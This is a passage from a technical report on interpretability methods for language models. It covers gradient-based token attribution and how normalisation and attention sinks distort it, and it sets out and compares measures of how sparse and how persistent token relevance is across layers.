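After the last layer, the norm scores are zero everywhere except at the last position, no matter how many words of the prompt the model relied on. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 99.9% of the positions therefore score zero, and a chart of sparsity against depth must end at that figure. Geva and colleagues observed that the last position had "virtually all relevance" at the end, which they said was to be expected from a model that writes from left to right.

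The effect is exact only after the last layer, but it casts doubt on the trend leading up to it. Everything the prediction depends on has to reach the last position by the end, so earlier positions generally become dispensable one after another as their information arrives there. The number of important positions would therefore fall even in a model that used every word, if it finished gathering the information before the end. Zhao and colleagues include a rival method that takes gradients at only one layer. They apply it at the output of the second-to-last layer, which is the deepest point where earlier positions still have gradients, and call this the "last causally connected layer".

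Even there, the gradients depend heavily on a single set of attention weights. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) shows that attention weights direct gradients backward as well as information forward. A head builds its output from value vectors, one computed from each position. The gradient at a value vector is a weighted sum of the gradients at its own position and all later ones, where each weight is the attention that position gives to the value vector. In the last layer, with a target at the last position, this sum has only one term, the last position's gradient multiplied by the attention weight it gives to the value vector. If a head puts 90% of its weight on one token, such as an attention sink, then 90% of the gradient signal through the head's value vectors goes to that token.

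The result is different when the target is a training loss, which adds up the next-token prediction errors at all positions. Every position that makes a prediction then has its own gradient after the last layer, and an early position can collect gradients from thousands of later ones. Chen and colleagues measured gradients of this kind. Their measurements show how strongly training acts on each position, so you can't use them to judge how much one prediction relied on it. The log-probability of a whole answer is an intermediate case. With a 50-token answer, the 50 positions that predict those tokens have gradients after the last layer. The first of these is the last position in the prompt, and the rest are in the answer.

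### Why the signed score misses what a block takes from a vector

Normalisation causes a further problem for the signed score. The argument below is this report's own derivation, not a published result, although one step comes from *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022). It applies to models that normalise the vector before each block, such as GPT-2 and Llama, and it ignores the small constant added to avoid dividing by zero.

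At a given position, let h be the vector before a given block, b the block's output, and h′ = h + b the vector after the block. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the target with respect to h and h′.

Now make h 1% longer without changing its direction. Normalisation removes the change, so the block computes exactly what it computed before, at this position and at all the others. Only the copy of h that bypasses the block gets longer, which moves h′ by 1% of h. The target therefore changes by 1% of g′ · h. But by the definition of the gradient, it also changes by 1% of g · h, so the two are equal:

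g · h = g′ · h = g′ · (h′ − b) = g′ · h′ − g′ · b

The signed score before the block is the signed score after it, minus g′ · b. You can repeat this for the next block and so on to the end of the network. After the last block, the signed score is zero at every position: at the last one because the final normalisation removes length too, and at the others because the gradient is zero. That leaves

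signed score at layer k = − (sum of g′ · b over all later blocks)

where each attention block and each feed-forward block counts separately, and g′ and b are the gradient and the output at the position being scored.

The formula holds in a two-component example with x = (2, 0). The block divides x by its length, which gives (1, 0), and copies the first component into the second, so its output is (0, 1). Adding this output to x makes the stream (2, 1), with length √5. The target is the stream's second component divided by its length, or 1/√5 = 0.447, and its gradient at (2, 1) is (−0.179, 0.358). The path through the block adds nothing to the signed score, so the score of x is 2 × (−0.179) = −0.358. The right side of the formula is −(0 × (−0.179) + 1 × 0.358), which is also −0.358.

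The target is positive only because the block detected something in x and wrote it into the second component. Yet the score is negative, which should mean that x works against the target. The score has measured dilution, because a longer x makes the block's output a smaller part of the total, and the final normalisation then shrinks that output.

The example also shows why the effect of slightly shrinking a vector can be a poor guide to that of removing it. If x shrinks to (0.2, 0), the block still outputs (0, 1), so the target rises to 0.98. If x is exactly zero, the stabilising constant makes the normalised vector zero too, so the block copies nothing and the target falls to 0. The signed score correctly predicts the rise when x shrinks a little, but gets the direction wrong for removal.

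So the signed score is negative when what later blocks add at this position raises the target on balance, and positive when it lowers the target. The sign does not show whether the information already at the position favours the prediction. This is true even at layer 0, because in these models the signed gradient times input of an embedding is also a sum over what later blocks write at its position. That is a good reason not to colour a prompt red and green by the sign of the raw score.

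Just before the last layer, the signed score is zero at every position but the last, even when the last position relies heavily on the others. Anything the last layer writes at an earlier position has zero gradient, so the sum has no terms left. A study that counted signed scores below a fixed threshold would therefore find almost complete sparsity one layer earlier than a study using the norm score. In 16-bit arithmetic, the computed signed scores at those earlier positions may be mostly rounding error, in which case their ranking would mostly reflect noise.

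Zhao and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this problem because it combines the scores from all layers and gives the largest weights to late ones, where the fewest terms are left. It still selected reasoning tokens better than competing methods. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 2.4%, compared with 4.3% for the best competing method. But its score also measures how much a token's vector helps when inserted into a run without the reasoning. When they removed that part and kept only gradient times activation, accuracy on a harder mathematics test with Llama-3.1-8B fell by up to 3.4 percentage points.

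The norm score doesn't vanish in this way, because products of opposite sign don't cancel when the norm is taken. At (2, 1) in the example, the products are −0.358 and 0.358, so the signed score is 0 and the norm score is 0.51. The norm score is therefore more usable than the signed score in deep layers.

How closely real models follow the formula depends on LayerNorm's stabilising constant, ε. Ali and colleagues proved that passing gradient times input back through LayerNorm multiplies the total score by ε / (ε + v), where v is the variance of the vector's components. They call this loss "relevance collapse". If ε is 0.00001, then 0.001% of the total remains when v is 1, and 9% remains when v is 0.0001, as it might be for very short embeddings. The formula should therefore be most accurate deep in the network, where the vectors are longer.

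Both effects also help check code. With a single next-token target, the gradients after the last layer should be exactly zero at every position except the last, and the signed score at the last position should be close to zero. If that score equals the target logit, the code has probably recorded the vector after the final normalisation instead of before it.

### Treating the normalising factor as a constant

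The usual fix is to treat the normalisation factor, which sets the vector's length, as a constant in the backward pass. The forward pass still computes it. In code, one extra instruction in each normalisation layer detaches the factor from the gradient computation. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) notes that this does not change the model's predictions.

In the example, the block's factor is fixed at 1/2 and the final factor at 1/√5. The block is then treated as copying half of x's first component, so its output lengthens as x does. The gradient at x becomes (0.224, 0.447), and the signed score is 2 × 0.224 = 0.447. This equals the target's whole value and exactly how far the target falls when x is set to zero. The score is still 0.447 after the block. Real blocks are more complicated, so these values won't match exactly.

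Ali and colleagues proposed this repair and a second one, which holds the attention weights constant. They tested both on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. For text, they replaced every token with a placeholder, then restored the tokens in order of their scores and plotted the probability of the correct class. On film-review sentences, the area under this curve was 0.847 for plain gradient times input, 0.907 with only the normalising factor held constant, 0.855 with only the attention weights held constant, and 0.908 with both. Random order gave 0.664. Fixing the normalising factor alone improved the result on all nine datasets, while fixing the attention weights alone made it slightly worse on two. The repaired backward pass was also a little faster because it had less to differentiate.

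They also checked completeness by comparing the sum of the scores with the model's output. The sum was close to the output with the repairs, but without them the scores for handwritten digits were almost anticorrelated with it. The minus sign in the formula above may be part of the reason, since blocks that raise the output lower the unrepaired scores.

Their models were classifiers, but Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, applied the same repair to attribution patching in language models, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. On 100 pairs of prompts, the correlation between the estimates and real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 for the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large. The gains were also large for the residual stream, where Nanda had found plain gradient estimates to be poor, and smaller for attention outputs. But Jafari and colleagues changed the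 backward rules for normalisation, attention weights and activation functions together, so their results don't show how much the normalisation repair contributed. They also replaced vectors with those from another prompt, not with zeros.

This combination is now common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) freezes the same three things to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. The rule for activation functions came later than the other two. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the early implementations by Ali and colleagues left it out. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) handle attention with a rule that approximates the softmax instead of freezing its output.

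Freezing the attention weights can hide part of a model's reliance on a word. A word can matter because of the information it supplies or because it directs attention to another word. In "The capital of France is", "capital" might help direct a head to the right information at "France". With the attention weights frozen, the score for "capital" leaves out that effect. Most of the improvement on the film reviews came from freezing the normalising factor, so it seems reasonable to freeze only that factor when counting the tokens a model uses, and to check whether also freezing the attention weights changes the count.

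An unrepaired map can still look sensible. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) studied image models in which normalisation layers without a suitable rule drove the total score to zero deep in the network, or in which the total grew several times too large. The maps still pointed to the right object, because scores that add up to zero still have a highest value. The same could happen with a heat map of a language model's prompt.

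Holding the normalising factor constant does not fix the problem at the last layer. It changes the gradient at the last position, but the gradients at all other positions are still zero, so the last position still has 100% of the score.

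## Turning scores into a figure for sparsity and for persistence

Scoring every position at every layer gives a table with one row per layer and one column per position. Sparsity is how uneven the scores within a row are. Persistence is whether positions with low scores in one row also have low scores in later rows. A model could show one without the other, so each needs its own figure.

A ten-token prompt might have scores of 50, 12, 8, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 at some layer. They add up to 100, so each score is also a percentage of the total.

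### Four ways to measure sparsity

The simplest figure is the share of tokens that score no more than some fraction t of the highest score. With n tokens, it is

sparsity = (number of tokens with score ≤ t × highest score) / n

If t is 10%, the cutoff here is 5. Tao and colleagues count a token as important only if it scores above the cutoff. Four tokens do, so sparsity is 60%. Two more score exactly 5, and counting them as important would lower sparsity to 40%. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "sparsity" for the number of tokens above a threshold, so a higher figure there means a less sparse explanation.

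Another option is the share of the total that the top tokens hold:

top-k share = (sum of the k highest scores) / (sum of all scores)

The top token holds 50% and the top three hold 70%. You can also set k as a percentage of the tokens, which makes prompts of different lengths easier to compare.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, takes every score into account. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and divide each by the total to get p₁ to pₙ. Then

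Gini = 1 − (2/n) × Σ pₖ (n − k + ½)

In the example the sum is 2.44, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.2 × 2.44 = 0.51. It is 0 when all scores are equal and 1 − 1/n (0.9 for ten tokens) when one token has the entire total.

The effective number of tokens is the exponential of the entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The entropy of the ten scores is 1.74, and its exponential is 5.7. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains that, for collections in general, this exponential is the number of types a perfectly balanced collection would need to be equally diverse. The ten scores are therefore about as spread out as 5.7 equal ones. Only a removal test can show whether six tokens would be enough for the model to make its prediction.

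Ecologists count species with a family of such figures called Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula, (Σ pₖ^q)^(1/(1−q)), in which a higher order q gives more weight to the dominant species. The exponential of the entropy is the limit as q approaches 1. For the ten scores, order 0 gives 10, order 1 gives 5.7 and order 2 gives 3.5, so an "effective number" is hard to interpret unless the paper that reports it states the order.

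No single figure describes the whole distribution. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) scored 409,330 tokens of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning on that advice had raised each token's likelihood. The top 10% of tokens held 50.5% of the total score, almost the same share as in the ten-score example, but the Gini coefficient was 0.71, compared with 0.51 in the example. The scores of the remaining 90% of tokens were much more unequal than the nine lower scores in the example.

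### How one high score changes the result

The first token of a prompt often scores high because it is an attention sink. The table shows how changing only the first score affects the example.

| | First score 20 | First score 50 | First score 130 | First token removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, 10% rule | 0% | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| Share held by top token | 29% | 50% | 72% | 24% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
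| Effective number | 8.1 of 10 | 5.7 of 10 | 3.2 of 10 | 8.1 of 9 |

The other nine scores are the same in every column. When the first token scores 50, the 10% rule sets the cutoff at 5 and classes six of them as unimportant. Without the first token, the highest score is 12, the cutoff drops to 1.2, and all nine count as important. Because the cutoff depends on the highest score, a chart of rising sparsity might show only that one token's score grew from layer to layer. The other figures also depend on the first token, but they change gradually.

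Sparsity measured with a threshold can even rise when it should fall. If you take 1 from the token that scores 6 and give it to one that scores 3, the scores become more equal, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.51 to 0.50. But the 6 becomes a 5, which no longer exceeds the cutoff, so the sparsity measured with the threshold rises from 60% to 70%.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures of sparsity against six tests. Sparsity should fall when some score is moved from a high item to a lower one, or when the same amount is added to every item. It should rise when one item is made much larger, or when items that score zero are added. It should stay the same when every score is multiplied by a constant, or when the whole list is duplicated. Only the Gini coefficient passed all six tests. Counting items under a fixed threshold passed only the test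 of adding zeros. Setting the threshold relative to the maximum and reporting a share instead of a count makes the measure pass the multiplying and duplicating tests too, but the result then depends on the single highest-scoring token.

The test of adding a constant matters for gradient times input because a component shared by all embeddings can shift every score. Adding 5 to each of the ten scores would lower the Gini coefficient to 0.34 and sparsity under the 10% rule from 60% to 0%.

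### Which figures need non-negative scores

The top-k share, the Gini coefficient and the effective number all divide by the total, so they need non-negative scores. If the token that scores 12 scored −12 instead, the total would drop to 76, the top token would appear to hold 66% of it, and the entropy formula would require the logarithm of a negative number. The 10% rule would still give an answer, but it would class the second-strongest token as unimportant because −12 is below 5.

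Norm scores avoid the problem. With signed scores, you can take absolute values, as *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) does before computing the Gini coefficient, or keep only the positive scores, as Masud and Parvez do. In the example, the top token holds 50% of the total if you take absolute values and 57% if you drop the −12. Absolute values are better for studying reliance, as they are for ranking tokens.

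Either way, the percentages are shares of the total score, not of the model's output. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, ranks tokens by a norm score but uses the signed sum to check completeness.

### How prompt length affects the figures

A longer prompt might contain twice as many tokens of every kind, or the same useful tokens plus some padding. The table compares the original ten scores with a list that has each score twice and with one that adds ten zeros.

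| | Original 10 tokens | Each score twice | Ten zeros added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, 10% rule | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Share held by top token | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Share held by top 10% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Effective number | 5.7 | 11.4 | 5.7 |

The Gini coefficient stays the same when you duplicate the list of scores and rises when you add padding. The effective number doubles when you duplicate the list and stays the same when you add padding. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that all Hill numbers double in this way, a property called replication. Hurley and Rickard want a measure that ignores duplication, though they admit that this requirement is controversial. The Gini coefficient suits questions about what proportion of a prompt matters, while the effective number suits questions about roughly how many tokens matter.

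Length also affects the 10% rule because the highest of 1,000 scores is usually higher than the highest of ten. If you draw scores at random from an exponential distribution, where low values are common and high ones increasingly rare, the rule gives a sparsity of roughly 25% for ten tokens and 53% for 1,000. The average Gini coefficient rises only from 0.45 to 0.50. A comparison of short and long prompts could therefore show greater sparsity in the long ones even if the underlying distribution were the same.

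The count of tokens also depends on which tokens you leave out. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) shows maps of gradient times activation at layers 0, 29 and 79 of a model that classifies patients as high or low risk. The maps omit the chat-format markers for readability, although the model still received them. Omitting them is harmless in a picture, but it changes the total used to calculate a sparsity figure. In Nguyen's trivia questions, such markers had 36% of the absolute score, so leaving them out would raise a token's share from 5% to 7.8% with no change in the model.

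### Words split into several tokens

Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can split the same word differently. Suppose the word that scores 50 becomes two tokens that score 25 each. The cutoff under the 10% rule drops to 2.5, which is below every score in the list, so sparsity falls from 60% to 0%. The Gini coefficient falls to 0.42 and the effective number rises to 8.1 of 11.

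You can avoid this by merging the pieces back into words, but there are several ways to do it. *ABLE*, which compares 239 models with different tokenizers, spreads each token's score evenly over its characters and adds up the character scores in each word. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives a word the highest score among its pieces. If the scores are norms, you can also take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the length of all the pieces' products taken together. For the two pieces that score 25 each, these methods give 50, 25 and 35.4, and the 10% rule gives sparsities of 60%, 0% and 20%.

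Adding is right for signed scores because the first-order estimate for removing both pieces is the sum of their separate estimates. For norm scores, the combined length matches the score's definition. The separate scores can still be useful. *DePass* (2025) gives an example in which "Catalonia" is split into "Catal" and "onia", and notes that a high score on one piece can show which part of a word triggered the model's memory of the whole.

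### Averaging over many prompts

To get one figure for a whole dataset, you can compute sparsity for each prompt and average the results, or average the scores first and compute sparsity once. The second method can hide sparsity. For example, the ten-token prompt and another with the same scores in reverse order each have a sparsity of 60%, a Gini coefficient of 0.51 and an effective number of 5.7. If you average the two score lists position by position, you get 26.5 at each end and values between 5 and 7.5 elsewhere. Sparsity drops to 0%, the Gini coefficient drops to 0.36, and the effective number rises to 7.6.

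*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) applies the Gini coefficient to averaged attributions to train models that use few features. Averaging makes sense when each feature means the same thing in every example. In prompts, position 7 can hold any word, so averaging by position mixes unrelated tokens. The first position is the main exception. If it is an attention sink in every prompt, averaging keeps its peak and flattens the rest.

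A separate problem is that prompts with larger gradients can dominate the pooled result. Suppose a second prompt has ten equal scores of 100. Its top 10% of tokens account for 10% of its total, compared with 50% in the first prompt, so the average is 30%. But if you pool all 20 tokens without normalising, the top 10% are two tokens from the second prompt, and they account for 18% of the total. Dividing each prompt's scores by their total before pooling removes this difference in scale.

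Masud and Parvez pooled tokens from 6,849 responses of about 60 tokens each, so a few responses could have supplied a disproportionate share of their top 5%. They checked how much differences between responses affected another finding, that words expressing certainty were overrepresented among the top 1% of tokens. When they compared only tokens that were about equally predictable, these words appeared there 1.86 times as often as expected in Llama (the median over five groups). The figure fell to 1.49 when they centred the scores within each response, so some of the effect came from whole responses scoring high.

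### Measuring persistence

Suppose a later layer gives the ten tokens the scores 50, 3, 3, 4, 12, 8, 6, 4, 5 and 5. These are the same ten numbers in a different order, so every sparsity figure is unchanged. But under the 10% rule, the second, third and fourth tokens have become unimportant, and the fifth, sixth and seventh have become important.

The most direct measure of persistence is the overlap between the low-scored sets at layers k and m:

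overlap = (number of tokens low at both layers) / (number low at layer k)

Three of the six tokens that were low at the first layer are still low, so the overlap is 50%. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the same calculation for the top-scored features when comparing attribution methods. Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number that are low at either layer. Here that is 3 out of 9, or 0.33.

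Rank correlation uses the whole order and needs no cutoff. The Spearman correlation between the two layers is −0.07, so the two orders are almost unrelated. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the scores is 0.95 because the first token scores 50 at both layers and outweighs the other nine. A Pearson correlation reported as a measure of persistence may therefore reflect the persistence of the attention sink.

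A rank correlation can still hide changes at the top of the list. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares which attention heads, and which connections between parts of a model, matter before and after instruction tuning. For the connections, it reports Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair, and rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list. Qwen had a higher tau than Llama (0.70 vs. 0.66) but a much lower rank-biased overlap (0.53 vs. 0.83), so which model changed less depends on whether you compare the full list or mainly the top.

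The Jaccard index also depends on the cutoff. In the same study, the index for Qwen's connections was 0.67 for the top 10, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. The researchers dealt with this by fixing the cutoff in advance.

### The overlap expected by chance

Two random sets that each contain 30% of the tokens share, on average, 30% of their members. More generally, if a fraction b of all tokens is low at the later layer, a fraction b of any earlier set should be low there by chance. In the ten-token example, b is 60%, so the overlap of 50% is slightly below chance.

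High sparsity can make persistence look high even when many of the important tokens change. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 tokens score low at each of two layers, and that 95% of those low at the first are still low at the second. Chance alone would give 90%, and the overlap could not be below about 89%, because two sets of 900 tokens out of 1,000 must share at least 800. The other 5% are 45 tokens that became important at the second layer. Only 100 tokens are important there, so almost half of them scored low at the first layer. The same data therefore give an overlap of 95% for the low-scored tokens and 55% for the important ones.

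Two random sets that each contain a fraction b of the tokens have an expected Jaccard index of about b/(2 − b), or 0.18 for sets of 30%. *TOPS* (2026) reports values near zero between the sets of 128 tokens that different layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, select as most important. This model turns an image into 576 tokens, so random sets of 128 of them would give about 0.125. Values near zero would then mean that the layers agree less than random sets would.

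An overlap can also be far above chance and still too low to be useful. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TidalDecode*, selected the 256 tokens with the highest attention scores at each layer of Llama-3-8B, from contexts of 100,000 tokens. Neighbouring layers agreed well, but the set chosen at layer 3 contained on average less than 20% of the tokens that later layers chose. Choosing again at layer 13 raised this to almost 40%. Two random sets would share about 0.3% of their members, so even an overlap of 20% would be almost 80 times the chance level. With that overlap, a system that kept only the tokens chosen at layer 3 would still miss four out of five of the tokens that later layers ranked highest.

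A significance test shows only whether the overlap is greater than chance. *Rewired or Gated?* calculates the exact probability that two random sets would overlap as much as the observed ones, and even Qwen's modest 0.39 has a probability of about 3 in 10⁹³. Sets of tokens may also overlap more than random sets simply because the first and last positions score high in every prompt. A stricter baseline is the overlap between one layer on one prompt and a later layer on a different prompt of the same length, which shows how much persistence comes from position alone.

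Krishna and colleagues ranked the words in news articles by their importance to a classifier, once using gradient times input and once using the plain gradient. The two sets of top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, had 61% of their words in common. Two layers with a similar overlap differ about as much as those two methods did on the same model and text.

### Low at every later layer

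A system that drops a token at layer k can't bring it back, so overlap with the next layer isn't enough. The figure that matches this use is

persistence at layer k = (number of tokens low at k and at every later layer) / (number low at k)

Small changes between layers add up. If 5% of the tokens that still have low scores become important at each layer, only 36% will have stayed low after 20 layers, even though a chart of overlaps between neighbouring layers would show 95% throughout.

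The share expected by chance is harder to calculate here because neighbouring layers are not independent. You can instead compare against the same share for the tokens that were important at layer k. If 85% of the low tokens are low at every later layer, but so are 80% of the important ones, a low score at layer k is a poor reason to drop a token. The persistence figure should leave out the scores after the last layer, because persistence there is perfect by construction.

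### A minimal set of figures

A study of sparsity across layers should report at least:

- the number of tokens, which ones it left out, whether it merged them into words, and what it did with negative scores
- the share held by the top 10% of tokens, the Gini coefficient and the effective number at each layer, with and without the first token
- the median and range of these figures over prompts, calculated for each prompt separately
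- the overlap of the lowest 30% and of the highest 10% of tokens between layers, next to the chance levels of 30% and 10%
- the Spearman correlation between layers, without the first token
- the share of low tokens that stay low at every later layer, next to the same share for the other tokens

Choosing the low set by rank, such as the lowest 30%, keeps it the same size at every layer. With a threshold, the set grows as sparsity rises, and so does the overlap expected by chance.

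## Artefacts that make reliance look sparse, and how to check for them

A few tokens can hold most of the score even when the prediction depends on many tokens. One cause is the attention sink, a token that draws a lot of attention although it contains little information.

### Attention sinks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers* that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax forces each head's attention weights to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to that head. In many models the first token is BOS, a fixed marker for the beginning of the text.

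Because gradients flow back along the same attention weights, the first token also receives gradient from the positions after it. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink. They measured the gradient at the normalised input to the attention blocks in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and several other models. The norm of the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average norm for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the key vectors, which determine how much attention a position attracts.

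The gradient then passes back through RMSNorm, which shrinks it roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the vector it normalises. The first token's vector is very long. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the vector's values in Qwen3-4B grow by a factor of several hundred at layer 7 and then stay almost constant through the middle layers. Researchers call these values massive activations. Chen and colleagues found that the largest gradients shrink the most, so the gradient in the residual stream usually changes little from one block to the next.

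Chen and colleagues measured gradients, not norm scores, so the following example is an inference. Suppose the first token's gradient at the normalised input is 50 times as long as an ordinary token's, and its vector is 300 times as long. After RMSNorm, the gradient that reaches the residual stream through this block is only a sixth as long as an ordinary token's, so the plain gradient would rank the first token low. The norm score multiplies this gradient by the vector, which restores the factor of 300, so the first token can score up to 50 times as high as an ordinary one.

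A token with a massive activation may score much less, because RMSNorm's backward pass also removes the part of the gradient parallel to the vector. If one component made up nearly all of the vector's length, the gradient at that component would be almost zero and its product with the input would be small. If two components share the length, their products can be large and opposite, so they cancel in the signed score but not in the norm score. If the normalising factor is held constant, the score no longer depends on the vector's length. Each block's contribution is then the normalised vector times the gradient at that vector, so the massive activation no longer offsets the gradient sink.

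Under the 10% rule, even a moderate gradient sink can make reliance look sparse. If the first of 1,000 tokens scored 50 and the others all scored 1, sparsity would be 99.9%, even though the first token would account for less than 5% of the total score.

Chen and colleagues used the training loss, so the ratio may differ for a single next-token logit. *ADAG* (2026) measures attribution more directly, but for the activity of feed-forward neurons rather than the final prediction. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most of the attribution went to the BOS marker, so *ADAG* leaves it out of its input profiles.

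The strength of a gradient sink also depends on how the model was trained. When Chen and colleagues changed how a small model handles value vectors and trained it from scratch, the median ratio fell from about 40 to 5.6, but the attention sinks remained. Two models could therefore differ in measured sparsity because of their gradient sinks, even if both rely on the same number of words.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, show how much one token can affect a sparsity figure for attention. In LLaMA-8B, the average entropy of the attention weights was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. Taking exponentials gives effective numbers of 3.4 and 13.6 tokens. They also calculated contribution weights, which account for the length and direction of each value vector as well as the attention it receives. By that measure, the first token's average share fell from 71%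 to 14%, and leaving it out raised the entropy only from 1.79 to 2.27. (The paper prints the same shares for its 3B model, so one row may be a copying error.)

### Whether to leave the sink out

A sink can be necessary even if it carries no information about the prompt. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They attribute this to the vector pointing slightly away from the other tokens' value vectors, so that attending to it cancels the combined effect of many small, irrelevant contributions. Shi and colleagues found that weakening the massive activation improved performance somewhat, but they recommend keeping the sink.

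*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because of causal masking, the BOS marker contains no information about the rest of the prompt. That is a good reason to leave it out when you want to know which words affected an answer, but you should keep it when you want to know which positions the network needs to work properly.

The first position is harder to handle in models without a BOS marker, because it holds part of the prompt. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that these models also have sinks there. Leaving the position out discards a real word. Adding a neutral token, such as a line break, in front of the prompt may move the sink off the word, but it also changes the input.

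Leaving out only the first position may not be enough. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the BOS marker with the token at position 16. The marker still acted as a sink in its new position, while in Llama-2-7B the sink measure for position 1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. Qwen3-8B has several sinks. Cunningham and Cirone count a token as a sink if its cosine similarity to the BOS marker is above 0.95.

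Another rule, from Su and colleagues, counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than some multiple of the average, for example 1,000 times. Each position distributes a total weight of 1, so the average received is also 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the prompt. With a factor of 1,000, the rule would therefore never find a sink in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

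A chart across layers may show a sudden rise in sparsity where the massive activation appears, such as at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. If most of that rise disappears when you leave out the sinks, you can infer little from it about how many words the model used.

### When the prompt contains a spare copy

The function a + b − ab, which gave two useful inputs a score of zero, can also be written as

output = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

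Here a and b are the strengths of two copies of a fact. The gradient for a is 1 − b, so when b is 1, changing a has no effect on the output. The table shows what happens at different strengths.

| a | b | Output | Score of a | Score of b | Fall if you remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

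A low score can therefore mean that the prompt contains a spare copy. Removing one token at a time doesn't expose the problem, because in this function removing one copy lowers the output by exactly that copy's score.

Unequal copies can make reliance look sparse. In the last row, the stronger copy has 90% of the total score, even though the weaker copy alone would still give an output of 0.5. When both copies score near zero, they drop out of the ranking, and unrelated tokens make up a larger share of the total.

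*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this in visual documents. In MMDocRAG, a benchmark for answering questions from documents, 24% of the candidate lists contained both the quote labelled as evidence and another quote for the same fact. In a separate test, models received six pages, including the labelled evidence and a copy. Between 76% and 94% of their correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked only the labelled evidence, but only 20% to 53% did when they masked every copy. These remaining answers may have come from other clues or from information learned in training.

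Integrated gradients can help detect this kind of redundancy. On the path from zeros to the full prompt, both copies have the same strength α, and the gradient for each is 1 − α. This gradient averages 0.5 over the path, so each copy gets half the output. With m evenly spaced steps ending at the full prompt, each score is (m − 1)/(2m), which is 0 for one step, 0.25 for two and 0.45 for ten. A token that scores near zero with one step and much higher with ten may therefore have a copy elsewhere, although other kinds of saturation can produce the same pattern.

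You can also score a prompt that states the key fact once, then repeat that sentence in the prompt and score it again. If the original sentence loses most of its score while the model's answer stays the same, a low score from that model isn't evidence that a token is unimportant.

Some methods deliberately give duplicated text low scores. RISE, the method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), scores each part of the context only on what the model can't recover from the rest. This is useful for deciding what to cut from a prompt, but the number of high scores then measures how much of the text is irreplaceable, which may be far less than the model used.

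### Chat markers and punctuation

Chat-format markers can also hold a large share of the score, as they did in Nguyen's trivia questions. The same markers appear in every prompt, so high scores on them can raise the sparsity figure and make the ranking look more persistent. One check is to keep the markers and replace the question with an unrelated one. If the same tokens stay at the top, the ranking mostly reflects the format.

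These tokens may still carry useful information. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), five template tokens received 76% of an image generator's attention to the prompt "An apple", and interventions suggest that they also store the prompt's meaning. The 76% figure doesn't carry over to chat models, but in both kinds of model, markers that come after the user's text can collect information from it.

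Full stops can do the same. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) zeroed the vectors at almost every position in GPT-2 except those of full stops and question marks, and in layers 7 to 11 the model still performed well. When only the full stops and question marks were zeroed, performance dropped sharply. A high score for a full stop at layer 9 may therefore be correct, but it reflects information that the position has collected from the sentence. Other models behave differently. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary at any layer.

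Deleting such tokens from the text can also hurt the model's performance. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that removing punctuation and basic function words consistently lowered scores on a general-knowledge benchmark and on one that scatters facts through up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. The losses were especially large on the second.

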